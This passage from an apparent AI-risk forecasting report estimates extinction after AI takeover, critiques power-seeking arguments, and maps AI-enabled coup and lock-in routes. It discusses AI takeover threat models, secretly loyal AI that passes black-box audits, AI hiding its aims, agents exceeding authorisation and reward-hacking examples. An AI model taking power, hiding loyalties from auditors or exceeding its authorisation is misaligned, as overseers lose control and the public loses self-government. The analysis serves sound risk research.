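Neither Carlsmith's chain nor the one by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates the probability of extinction itself. Bentham's Bulldog called his 2.6% a "credence in extinction", but the wording he approved for Harms covers every future in which all humans die "or are otherwise radically disempowered". To estimate extinction risk, both chains need one more conditional probability, the chance that everyone dies if AI takes over.

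Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance that an AI takeover leads to human extinction at about 25%, counting extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. In the other 75% of takeovers, around 35% of people die on average, so the expected share killed across all takeovers is about half. The author warns that these are low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but gives reasons for each part of the estimate.

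The largest part, 15 percentage points, comes from industrial growth. AI systems trying to expand quickly might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere for materials, and humans would die as a side effect. But keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AI systems would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that cared about humans even very slightly might therefore spare them.

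Redwood Research gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motivation to spare people, either because they care themselves or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. There is about a 20% chance that a slight motivation isn't enough. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay matters, several AI systems might be racing one another and unable to agree on sparing anyone, or a very intelligent system might never act on such a small priority.

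Two other causes account for most of the remaining risk. An AI might kill everyone to make its takeover easier or more secure. The notes put the chance of this at 5% if industrial growth hasn't already caused extinction. A slight concern for humans would do little to protect them in this case, because sparing them could make the takeover fail. The AI might also want humans dead, or want to change them so drastically that they would count as dead, which accounts for another 4%. Any one of the three causes would be enough for extinction, so the last step in the chain is itself a small pathway estimate.

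A commenter on Redwood Research's notes accepted most of the reasoning but gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care even a little about humans. The commenter argued that training AI to have a real and lasting concern for humans would require alignment research to go very well, and that there would then probably be no takeover. A takeover would therefore be evidence that the AI doesn't care. If that is right, and AI systems that don't care would let everyone die, then about 85–90% of takeovers would lead to extinction.

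This is a good reason to lower the 85%, but it depends on treating alignment as nearly all or nothing. Training might give an AI both a dangerous aim that nobody intended and a weak concern for people, and the argument about industrial growth requires only a weak concern. The answer may also depend on how developers train the AI. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* deals with systems that learn by imitating humans, and treats gaining total control and then causing or allowing extinction as separate events. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an accurate imitator would be very unlikely to do both. This applies only to systems that remain imitators, however, and developers also train AI by rewarding it for results, which may give it aims that few humans have.

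Multiplying Carlsmith's 5.4% probability of takeover by the 25% chance that takeover leads to extinction gives a probability of extinction of about 1.4%. With the reader's view of AI motivation, the result is between 4.6% and 4.9%. Using his later takeover estimate of more than 10%, the two results are at least 2.5% and at least 8.5%. The assumed chance that takeover leads to extinction therefore changes the answer by a factor of more than three.

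The two estimates being multiplied also cover different kinds of takeover. Carlsmith's includes peaceful takeovers, but Redwood Research's excludes those achieved through trade in which the AI largely keeps its side of the bargain. Such takeovers are probably less deadly than violent ones, so 25% may be too high when applied to all of Carlsmith's takeovers.

Redwood Research thinks that moderate disagreement about the number of deaths shouldn't much change what people do, because humans would lose control of the future in any case. That is reasonable for somebody deciding how hard to work against takeover, but the disagreement matters more when comparing extinction with lock-in. If lock-in had a probability of 3%, it would be more likely than extinction if extinction had a probability of 1.4%, but less likely if that probability were 4.6%, even though both extinction figures are based on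 the same probability of AI takeover.

### What the multiplication takes for granted

A chain of premises describes one main route to catastrophe, and Carlsmith gives examples of power-seeking catastrophes that his premises leave out. People might build the systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy systems that didn't look attractive to deploy. Systems that lack one of his three properties might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and says he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if one of his premises turned out false.

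These omissions make his product a lower bound only if his numbers for the premises are right. If those numbers are too high, the true risk could be below 5%. He suspects they might be, because the scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also notes that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about it.

A chain also puts its steps in a fixed order. Any order is valid if the forecaster estimates each probability given the steps before it, but events can affect one another in both directions. In Bentham's Bulldog's chain, better alignment methods succeed or fail before people catch AI misbehaving. But an early incident could attract money and researchers, who then find better methods. It could also persuade developers to train away the visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause. A forecaster can include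 such feedback in the conditional probabilities, but it is easy to forget when the steps are listed separately.

Each probability must also be conditional on the earlier premises being true. In an appendix to his report, Carlsmith rewrote his argument in three steps, leaving out the premise about incentives, and lowered his probability for alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%. He reasoned that when incentives are weak, a badly aligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. Together, the two versions imply a probability of only about 15% for alignment difficulty in futures with weak incentives, so by his own estimates the 40% applies only to futures with strong incentives.

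The same requirement applies to the two 70% figures in the blogger's chain. If alignment is easy in half of possible futures and hard in the other half, and each method works 95% of the time in easy futures and 45% of the time in hard ones, then each method has a 70% chance overall. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is very probably hard, and the chance that the next method works falls to about 49%. Both methods then fail in about 15% of futures rather than 9%, and the total rises from 2.6% to 4.4%. The blogger says he did condition on the earlier failures, and he may have. If so, his 70% for better methods means he expects them to do as well after ordinary training has failed as he expected ordinary training to do before anyone had tried it.

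Finally, using a chain to estimate the whole risk assumes that the routes outside it are small enough to ignore. Harms thinks they are too large for that. Someone could use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, or humans could gradually lose influence because they cannot compete with AI. The blogger himself gives the misuse of AI by people 8%, about three times the total of his chain. Carlsmith deliberately excludes futures in which AI gives power to the wrong humans. This helps in a comparison with lock-in, because those futures belong in the lock-in estimate. Whether chains understate risk more generally needs a separate test.

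### Would misaligned AI want that much power?

Much of the case for alignment difficulty and power-seeking depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any aim, so AI systems with very different aims would all tend to seek it. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people move too easily between three claims:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
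- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

Proving the first claim would still leave the other two open. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Very few people want total and permanent control over humanity, and not only because they expect to fail. To reach Carlsmith's conclusion through instrumental convergence, one would have to show that AI systems would seek power even if it meant disempowering everyone.

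Even if AI is likely to be misaligned, it may not be dangerous, because misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that wanted people to drink slightly more green tea than they should would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad asks for a reason to expect much worse misalignment, such as AI that hardly minds disempowering humans, or that values another goal so highly that nothing else counts.

The usual examples of AI pursuing unintended goals come from simple systems. One was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that language models are much less prone to such errors because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer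 as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also examines mathematical theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which are meant to show that most goals favour keeping one's options open. He argues that they don't establish the strongest claim either.

Carlsmith and Harms made arguments in other contexts that can serve as replies. An AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. Harms argues that training on human approval teaches a model what its judges like to hear, and that if slaveholders had done the training, the model would have learned to defend slavery. Carlsmith similarly argues that penalising a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect. We can't tell from GPT-4o's refusal to spread tumours whether it has good values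 or has merely learned which answers people approve of, because an AI of either kind would have refused.

Thorstad also demands more than Carlsmith's argument requires. His strongest claim is about a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith needs only some of the systems in use to seek power and their combined effect to be disempowerment. No single system has to seek control of the whole world. Harms adds that even if the vast majority of powerful AI systems were aligned, a single rogue system might take control by threatening humanity with a weapon that could kill everyone. Thorstad could answer that the aligned majority would stop it. That may be true, but it would lower the estimated probability of disempowerment without showing that the power-seeking wouldn't happen.

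Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, which is a weaker claim than that it is improbable. Carlsmith didn't consider it established either, since he put the probability that alignment is difficult below 50%. If Thorstad persuaded a reader to halve Carlsmith's probabilities for both alignment difficulty and power-seeking, the total would be about 1.3%, near the bottom of Carlsmith's own range.

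The recent behaviour of AI agents is better evidence than a chatbot's answers to hypothetical questions. Agents that understand their instructions have sometimes gone beyond what their developers authorised, so understanding alone doesn't solve the problem. But breaking a rule to finish a task is far from seeking permanent control of humanity, and no AI is known to have had ambitions on the scale that Thorstad's third claim requires.

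### A checklist for judging a chain

1. If the last step is takeover, add the step to extinction before comparing the result with lock-in.
2. Check that neighbouring steps refer to the same event, especially if the numbers come from different authors.
3. Ask whether the forecaster's reasons for each number would still hold if all the earlier steps had happened.
4. Separate the steps about whether and when AI arrives from the steps about what it does. Two forecasters with similar totals may disagree sharply about one or the other.
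5. Look for routes that skip a step, and estimate them separately. Put futures in which people use AI to seize power into the estimate for lock-in, so as not to count them twice.
6. Vary one number at a time to see which matters most. In Carlsmith's chain, certainty about alignment difficulty or about disempowerment would multiply the result by 2.5, while certainty about catastrophe would raise it by only a twentieth.
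7. Note when the forecaster chose each number. If events have changed an early one, reconsider all the later ones as well.

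## Estimating a seizure of power by its pathways

Carlsmith's chain leaves out futures in which AI gives power to the wrong humans. To estimate how likely those futures are, a forecaster needs a list of the ways someone could take unchecked control of a state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a detailed list in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. They asked what makes coups difficult today, which of those difficulties AI could remove, and what routes to power this would open.

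### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Anyone who seizes power today needs many other people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. Davidson explained this on the podcast AXRP using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, in which Singh argues that a military coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to succeed. Soldiers don't want to fight on the losing side, so plotters capture radio stations, announce that the generals support them and hope that nobody contradicts them. Forethought cites successful coups by just 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. In established democracies, however, soldiers expect one another to defend the constitution, and hardly anybody attempts a coup.

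Someone seizing power would not need to win over soldiers and officials if AI could do their work. Forethought calls AI "singularly loyal" if it obeys one person or a small group above all. Such loyalty can be open. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and a company might train its research AI to follow any legal instruction, however unethical. Forethought expects pressure for AI that follows the law instead, especially in the armed forces, but leaders already have the authority to push for AI that obeys them. Rules for when AI should refuse an order are also hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. There may be little time to argue about this during a war or other emergency.

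AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve its owner or the public while working for somebody else. In April 2025, Forethought judged that secretly putting such a loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult, because the work would involve many people. An executive whose AI systems did all the research could avoid involving anyone else. It is uncertain whether auditors would find the loyalty. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams with access to a model's training data identified its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about loyalties that favour one actor and take effect only under a private condition. A coup would require more than misbehaviour in a few preselected cases. The AI would have to pursue its hidden master's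 interests reliably in situations nobody had planned for.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. A company usually has its newest models for months before the public does. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone brings three years of progress at the recent pace in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A four-month lead could then be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Within the company, AI might replace the researchers who now need access to the best models, and a chief executive could demand unrestricted use for himself.

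The evidence on concentration among developers is mixed. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and the cost of developing a leading model was growing about 2.5 times a year. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling to a third each year, so poorer rivals could often catch up within a year or two. More than twenty groups had trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Forethought thinks the forces for concentration are stronger. That judgment depends heavily on whether automated research speeds up progress, because a rival a year behind is a serious competitor at today's pace but might not be at a much faster one.

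### Three routes to a coup

A head of state, a senior officer, the head of an AI company or a skilled hacker could stage a coup with military AI. The command structure might make the AI obey one person, its developer might have hidden a loyalty in it, or somebody might break into it. In each case, the AI must be able to operate weapons without human soldiers, and the armed forces must have deployed it widely. They needn't have automated everything. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of the systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. The main obstacle today is that humans operate the weapons, so although hackers already find weaknesses in military computers, they cannot take control of an army that way.

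Past coups are of limited use for estimating the probability of this route. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but says they have been rare in mature democracies and more common in countries that mix democracy with autocracy. Based on this record, a coup in a country like the United States seems very unlikely as long as soldiers can refuse to take part. The record is much less reassuring once robots have replaced the soldiers.

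Secretly loyal weapons would also be technically difficult to build. Davidson told AXRP that a real automated force would contain hundreds of different AI systems. A company's AI would have to design them so that one person could control them all, while the military and its contractors checked the designs for signs of foreign interference. Even if the plot succeeded, somebody could discover it years later by running a better test on a stored copy of the model. A president has less to hide, because he can claim that the robots ought to obey him. The command-structure version is therefore technically easier, but opponents would have more time to object.

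Somebody could also build a private armed force. The most likely person to do so is the chief executive of an AI company, although a head of state or senior officer could abuse the procurement system to build a personal guard. Today, building an armed force takes many people and a long time, so the authorities would notice and stop it. To avoid this, AI would have to design the weapons and run the factories with almost no human workers. Forethought finds it more plausible that the executive would first build a huge civilian industry with general-purpose robots, and switch it to weapons only when the government tried to break up the company. Antitrust cases often take years, which might be too slow to prevent this.

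There is little precedent for seizing power with a secretly built force. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons for a coup. The nearest cases involved rich American companies in poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a military coup. He also thought that secretly building a force depends much more on extremely capable AI than taking over an automated army does. A forecaster who doubts that AI will become that capable should give the secret route a very low probability.

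An elected leader can seize power without military AI or a private force by dismantling the checks on his power. He fills the courts and legislature with supporters, prosecutes opponents selectively, and replaces officials who might refuse his orders. AI could help with surveillance and political strategy, and could do the officials' jobs. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. The obstacles today are courts, elections, a free press, and the leader's dependence on people who can refuse orders or leak information.

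This route has the most evidence because leaders have followed it without AI. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020, and checks on leaders have also weakened in Hungary and Poland. But V-Dem found that most such episodes later reverse, so a forecaster should distinguish the chance that a leader starts down this route from the chance that he finishes it. AI might matter most to the second. It would need skill at long-term political strategy, which Davidson expects to develop later than skill at coding or mathematics because success is harder to measure during training.

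### Slower changes that need no coup

Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration, a future in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. Coups could contribute to it, but so could economic forces and what she calls epistemic interference, which damages people's ability to understand events and coordinate in response.

The economic worry is that AI could make most people's work worthless. Governments now have a financial reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, that reason would disappear, and people without jobs couldn't strike. In a more extreme version, one company or country grows faster than everyone else for so long that it owns over 99% of the world's resources. By comparison, according to 80,000 Hours, no country currently earns more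 than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%.

Oil states provide some evidence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar recalled that oil supplies around 90% of government revenue in Equatorial Guinea, 70% in the Gulf states and 30% in Norway. Of these, only Norway is a democracy. Its institutions may already have been strong when the oil money arrived, which would be encouraging for today's democracies. Or 30% may be too little to make a government independent of its taxpayers, which would be worrying if nearly all revenue eventually comes from AI. There are too few countries in this comparison to tell which explanation is right.

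Public understanding could start to suffer without any plot, if events moved too fast for people to follow. People would then rely on AI to tell them what mattered, and its makers could bias its advice. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that most people still get their news from established outlets and are harder to mislead than many suppose, as a study co-written by Hugo Mercier had found. Hadshar agreed that things could turn out fine. She was less concerned about the general public than about journalists and judges, who might be unable to keep up without AI. Her profile calls this the least studied of the dynamics and says it would probably not be enough by itself.

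She described to 80,000 Hours how these changes might combine in the United States. In her scenario, elections continue and nobody sends soldiers into the street, but parties use biased AI from large technology companies to choose their candidates. Most voters have no job, so they support whoever offers the most generous state benefits. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

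Only part of this belongs in an estimate of a seizure of power, because a whole industry can gain influence without any single person or small group having unchecked control. A forecaster should add a separate route for futures in which a small group gains unchecked control without a coup. For futures in which wealth and confusion make a coup easier, the forecaster should raise the probabilities of the existing routes. Davidson considers these slower changes important, but Hadshar puts more weight on them. She also expects that manual workers may become more valuable for a while before robots replace them, which would give people more bargaining power to strengthen institutions during that time.

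### Turning the list into a number

When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked Davidson to justify his 10% for a coup in the United States, Davidson called the number "very made up" and then broke it into steps. He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain at least a little more power. He gave two further steps about a 40% chance each. One was that a leader would do something egregious, such as ordering that the AI be made secretly loyal to them, before anyone had introduced effective checks. The other was that the plan would work. Multiplying these two gives 16%, so the earlier steps would need a joint probability of a little over 60% for the total to be 10%.

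Davidson then said that the total should perhaps be higher, because either a company or the executive branch could carry out the coup, and the probabilities of the two routes might need to be added. Simply adding them would probably overstate the total, however, because both routes depend on some of the same conditions.

Take three routes with invented probabilities. An elected leader has a 4% chance of removing the checks on his power with AI, somebody has a 3% chance of staging a coup with military AI, and a company executive has a 2% chance of taking over with a private force. If the routes are independent:

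P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 8.7%

If all three depend entirely on one cause, the answer is just 4%, the probability of the likeliest route. To find a figure in between, the forecaster can first estimate the probability of a condition that every route requires, such as the existence of highly capable AI that will obey one person. Call that condition C. If the routes are independent once C holds, then:

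P(at least one succeeds) = P(C) × [1 − (1 − p₁ ÷ P(C)) × (1 − p₂ ÷ P(C)) × (1 − p₃ ÷ P(C))]

The three original probabilities stay the same in every row below. Only the probability of the shared condition changes.

| Probability of the shared condition | Chance of each route if it holds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4%, 3%, 2% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 8%, 6%, 4% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 40%, 30%, 20% | 6.6% |
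| 5% | 80%, 60%, 40% | 4.8% |
| 4% | 100%, 75%, 50% | 4.0% |

A shared condition with a probability of 50% hardly changes the total. The overlap matters only if the condition is improbable and a coup is very likely once it holds. Somebody who expects powerful, obedient AI can therefore treat the routes as nearly independent, or even add their small probabilities, since the sum is only 9%, but somebody who considers such AI very unlikely cannot. If such AI arrived, the risk would rise to about 17% in the 50% row and about 66% in the 10% row.

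It is usually easier to estimate the probability of the shared condition first, and then the probability of each route if that condition holds. This also exposes unreasonable estimates. A forecaster who gives the shared condition a 5% chance and a seizure of power by the elected leader a 4% chance has implied that the leader would succeed in four out of five futures with such AI, and may not believe that.

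The figure also applies to only one country. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia were at greater risk of an AI-enabled executive coup than the United States because their leaders already hold so much power. A coup there, however, might only cement an existing autocracy. An estimate covering all the countries that could matter globally has to combine the risks across countries as well as routes, and again account for causes they share. Whether any resulting regime would spread and last is a separate question.

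### Four assumptions behind the figure

A forecaster who combines the routes needs them to be distinct, but they overlap easily. In one of Forethought's examples, a president uses exclusive access to hacking AI to take over the army's robots and then disbands the legislature. This could count as a military coup or as an elected leader removing the checks on his power, and a forecaster who includes it under both counts it twice. The independence formula doesn't correct this, because it treats the two entries as separate opportunities to seize power. One solution is to sort futures by who takes power first. Each future then belongs to only one entry, and the forecaster can add the probabilities.

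The list must also be complete. Forethought leaves out several routes that it considered, without judging how plausible they are. An AI company might legally buy up most of a country's resources, somebody might use extremely persuasive AI to convince people to hand over the government, or somebody might release a rogue AI that seizes power and hands it back to them. Adding an entry for "other routes" is crude, but omitting them gives them a probability of zero. An independent 1% for these routes would raise the combined estimate from 8.7% to about 9.7%.

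Somebody must also be willing to try. Forethought makes no claim about how many people would be, and this is probably the most important information missing for turning its list of routes into a probability. It suggests that many would-be rulers might start by seeking only moderate power, or act only if an easy opportunity arose. The risk depends as much on how many people get the opportunity as on their characters. If twenty people in succession each had a 1% chance of making a serious attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 18%. If the dangerous period lasts only a few years, as Davidson expects, far fewer people will get the opportunity, and the forecast will depend more on who they are.

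The last assumption is that the AI obeys the person who seizes power. It only has to obey during the coup, but futures in which it later overthrows the ruler count as AI takeover and must be left out of the lock-in estimate. Misalignment could also prevent some coups. Filan suggested on AXRP that an executive who had created a secretly loyal AI would know that AI can hide its aims, and should worry that it was hiding some from him too. Even a 5% risk might be too much for somebody whose life is already comfortable.

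Davidson replied that the company could teach the AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for itself. A company already willing to release the AI might not see the secret loyalty as adding much danger. But he accepted that an executive planning a coup would want to push the AI into the military faster than usual, and that fear of misalignment could prevent this. The company route is therefore somewhat less likely if executives take misalignment seriously, but such fear offers little protection against someone who is wrongly confident that the AI is safe.

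### Rivals, institutions and other people's AI

Sceptics first point out that many people would lose from a seizure of power. Most voters don't want a dictator, and neither do most billionaires, generals or heads of rival companies. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that they might still fail to act together, because events moved too fast or because they didn't understand what was happening. She added that companies are already racing to develop powerful AI first and that the United States openly seeks dominance in it, even though the race may leave everyone worse off. These are good reasons why opponents could fail, but they don't show that failure is likely. Opponents would have the most warning if an elected leader removed checks over several years, and the least if someone secretly built a force in a few months, though building that force would require the most advanced AI.

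The slowness of institutions may also protect them. Qureshi said that armed forces take a long time to buy new technology and that existing suppliers resist competition. Hadshar answered that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years under the pressure of war. She feared a process that is "slow, slow, slow, and then suddenly it's really fast", because a military with little experience of AI would have to check it in a hurry. If one company were far ahead, the military might also need that company's AI to check the AI it was buying. Slow procurement would still lower the probability of a seizure of power by 2070 if it lasted until governments had settled who should control automated weapons, but a delay followed by a rush would mainly postpone the risk.

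The most direct objection is that other people will have strong AI too. 80,000 Hours accepts that power may remain distributed if AI doesn't speed up AI research much, or if competition keeps giving the public better models. When Filan raised this objection on AXRP, Davidson answered that a leader in sole control of the army's robots doesn't need better AI than his opponents have. The opponents could use their own AI for advice, but they couldn't install it in the government's machines.

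The objection therefore lowers the probability of some routes more than others. Suppose the forecaster in the example accepts it and lowers the probability of a seizure by a private force from 2% to 0.5% and of a coup with military AI from 3% to 2%. The probability for the elected leader stays at 4%, because his route relies more on existing authority. If the routes are independent, the total probability falls from 8.7% to about 6.4%.

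### When a plausible story seems probable

Each of Forethought's routes comes with a short story that shows how the parts fit together but can also make the route seem more likely than it is. In one story, Dr Nathan Reeves runs the American government's single AI project and ends up as head of state. The government must first centralise AI development and give him broad authority over it. He must replace his researchers with AI that answers to him, and then decide to make all later systems secretly loyal to him. Every test must miss this loyalty, the military must deploy the systems, and his robots must prevail at the crucial moment. Each event is easy to believe once the previous one has happened. But if each of these seven conditions had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the story would have a probability of only about 8%.

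A forecaster should estimate the probability of a coup using secretly loyal weapons from its general requirements: somebody in a position to insert the loyalty wants to, the loyalty survives testing, and the military deploys enough of the affected systems. The probability of one specific scenario is lower, because other people could use such weapons in other ways. Details such as the name of the project or the quarrel that provokes the coup make the scenario more vivid, but they cannot make this route to power more likely.

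## Estimating whether a seizure becomes global and permanent

To get from a seizure of power in one country to lock-in, a forecaster needs two more conditional probabilities:

P(lock-in) = P(unchecked control of a powerful state) × P(global | control) × P(permanent | global)

The first factor can be larger than the probability of a new seizure, because some rulers already hold authoritarian power. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, home to 74% of the world's people. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, 57 of these are electoral autocracies and 35 are closed ones, where rulers face even fewer checks. A forecaster who starts only from coups would leave out China, a leading developer of AI with one of the lowest democracy scores in the survey.

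### What has ended tyrannies

Foreign armies brought down Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without invading it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites Caplan's argument that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Only a regime without serious rivals escapes both dangers, so better policing at home would not be enough. AI could produce such a regime by giving one state a large enough lead to conquer the others or threaten them into obedience.

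Popular revolts often succeed because the regime's essential supporters, such as the army, join in or stand aside. If the regime relied on loyal AI instead, the population would have to defeat its forces outright, and Finnveden and colleagues think this implausible if the difference in power is large enough. Surveillance and lie detection would also help the regime find conspirators early. 80,000 Hours notes that new technology could also help resistance movements share information, but this would do little against an army that cannot defect.

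Rulers also fall to their own generals and ministers. According to *Paths to Power*, a review in Al Majalla, the book *How Dictatorships Work* draws on a database of 280 autocratic regimes and finds that rulers who take control of the security forces or build a ruling party tend to stay in power. Barbara Geddes, who co-wrote the book, had argued earlier that one-party regimes last longer than military or personal ones because the factions of a ruling party are always better off together, as the political scientist Steffen Kailitz summarises it. A ruler with AI soldiers would control the security forces more completely than any dictator so far, and could do without a party. His regime would resemble the personal dictatorships that Geddes expected to be less durable. But her explanation depends on factions that the ruler has to keep content, and his regime might have none. Splits would still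 be possible while people did some of the essential work, or within the small group that decided whom the AI should obey.

It is less clear how much succession matters. Caplan thought it was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people didn't age. A leader's death also doesn't necessarily end his regime. After Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, who came from the same leadership group, succeeded him and continued to govern by the same basic rules (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014).

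These findings are compatible if most dictators lose power before old age can matter. Once AI had removed the other threats, ageing would be the main one left, and a ruler would gain far more than four years by escaping it. He might try medicine, or he could leave his AI in charge. 80,000 Hours reports that Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, put public money into longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people.

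### How long a regime would last

Suppose a regime has the same chance h of ending every year. It survives one year with probability 1 − h, so its chance of surviving t years is:

P(lasts t years) = (1 − h)ᵗ

| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
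| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A regime with a 1% risk of ending each year is already unusually durable, with even odds of lasting about 69 years. Even the Kim family had ruled North Korea for only 76 years when 80,000 Hours wrote its profile.

The risks from each cause of collapse add up, so a ruler who wants to last has to deal with every cause. If foreign defeat, revolt, elite splits and succession each have a 0.5% chance of ending a regime in any year, the total risk is about 2% a year. If the ruler eliminates revolt and elite splits, the risk is still about 1% a year, and the regime has almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years.

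An estimate of h from data on past autocracies depends on what the dataset counts as an ending. Geddes and colleagues count any breakdown of a regime, even if another autocracy follows, as often happens. V-Dem measures how democratic each country is. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, but that figure does not cover how long autocracies last before they begin. In 2025, 18 countries were becoming more democratic and 44 less so, and the share of the world's people living in autocracies had risen from 50% to 74% in twenty years. This trend makes it more likely that an autocrat will control a powerful state when advanced AI arrives, but it is not evidence that his rule would be permanent. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, observes that the current wave of autocratisation is much slower than those of the twentieth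 century and typically involves less consolidation and violence.

Even a perfect record of how long past autocracies lasted might not predict how long one run with AI would last, because every past regime depended on human soldiers and officials, had mortal leaders, and faced foreign rivals. No government has ever ruled the whole world, so the record contains no examples of the kind of regime that matters most.

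When h is uncertain, a regime's chance of lasting is the average of its chances under each possible value of h, weighted by how likely each value is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new regime's yearly risk of ending is 10%, as it might be if AI made little difference, and a 50% chance that AI cuts it to 0.1%. Averaging the chances of survival in the two cases gives the regime about a 45% chance of lasting a century, nearly all of it from the case where the risk is 0.1%. Calculating from the average risk of about 5% would give 0.6%, which is far too low. Over long periods, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on how likely AI is to make the risk tiny, and past regimes provide very little evidence about that.

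Lock-in requires a regime's yearly risk of ending to keep falling. If that risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the regime has about a 13% chance of lasting forever. This report counts a regime as locked in if its chance of ever ending is below 1%. To meet that standard with the same halving, the risk would have to start at about 0.005% a year, or 1 in 20,000.

### How AI could bring the risk close to zero

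*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could make regimes this stable. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. This is a lower standard than superhuman AI. Finnveden and colleagues make three claims about a world with AGI:

1. People will be able to preserve detailed statements of their values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
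2. With enough investment, they could build institutions run by AGI that competently pursue those values until something outside stops them or the values themselves require them to stop.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

The first claim depends on storing minds rather than texts. We can't tell what the people who wrote the Bible would think of a new technology, because they didn't write down enough of their views. A ruler could leave behind an AI that had learned over a long time how he would want many kinds of difficult cases decided, or perhaps a digital copy of his brain. Whenever his instructions were unclear, the regime could start a fresh copy and ask it.

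Digital storage also makes accidental changes extremely unlikely. A computer can keep several copies of the same data and use the version that most of them share. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point in the data, a majority of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001% of the time. These figures assume that errors in different copies are independent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so a regime would keep copies in many parts of the world.

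But an AI's goals could change even if they were stored perfectly, because it has to keep learning about the world to govern it. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that experience can change, and the same might be true of AGI. A regime could limit this by regularly resetting its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. Less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones, and large numbers of copies could vote on important decisions. The regime could also test its systems in simulated emergencies and examine their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. If some argument or piece of information reliably changed their goals, the regime could withhold it from them, and in the extreme case it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such measures could practically eliminate internal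 drift.

External threats are easier to deal with if the regime starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build many more loyal AI systems than there are people or disloyal AI systems, and even assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the cost to fall a long way. Such extreme surveillance would probably be unnecessary, because the regime might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or escaping into space to found one. Finnveden and colleagues' main doubt is about computer security, since a hack might cause worldwide damage in a centralised world that it couldn't cause in a divided one.

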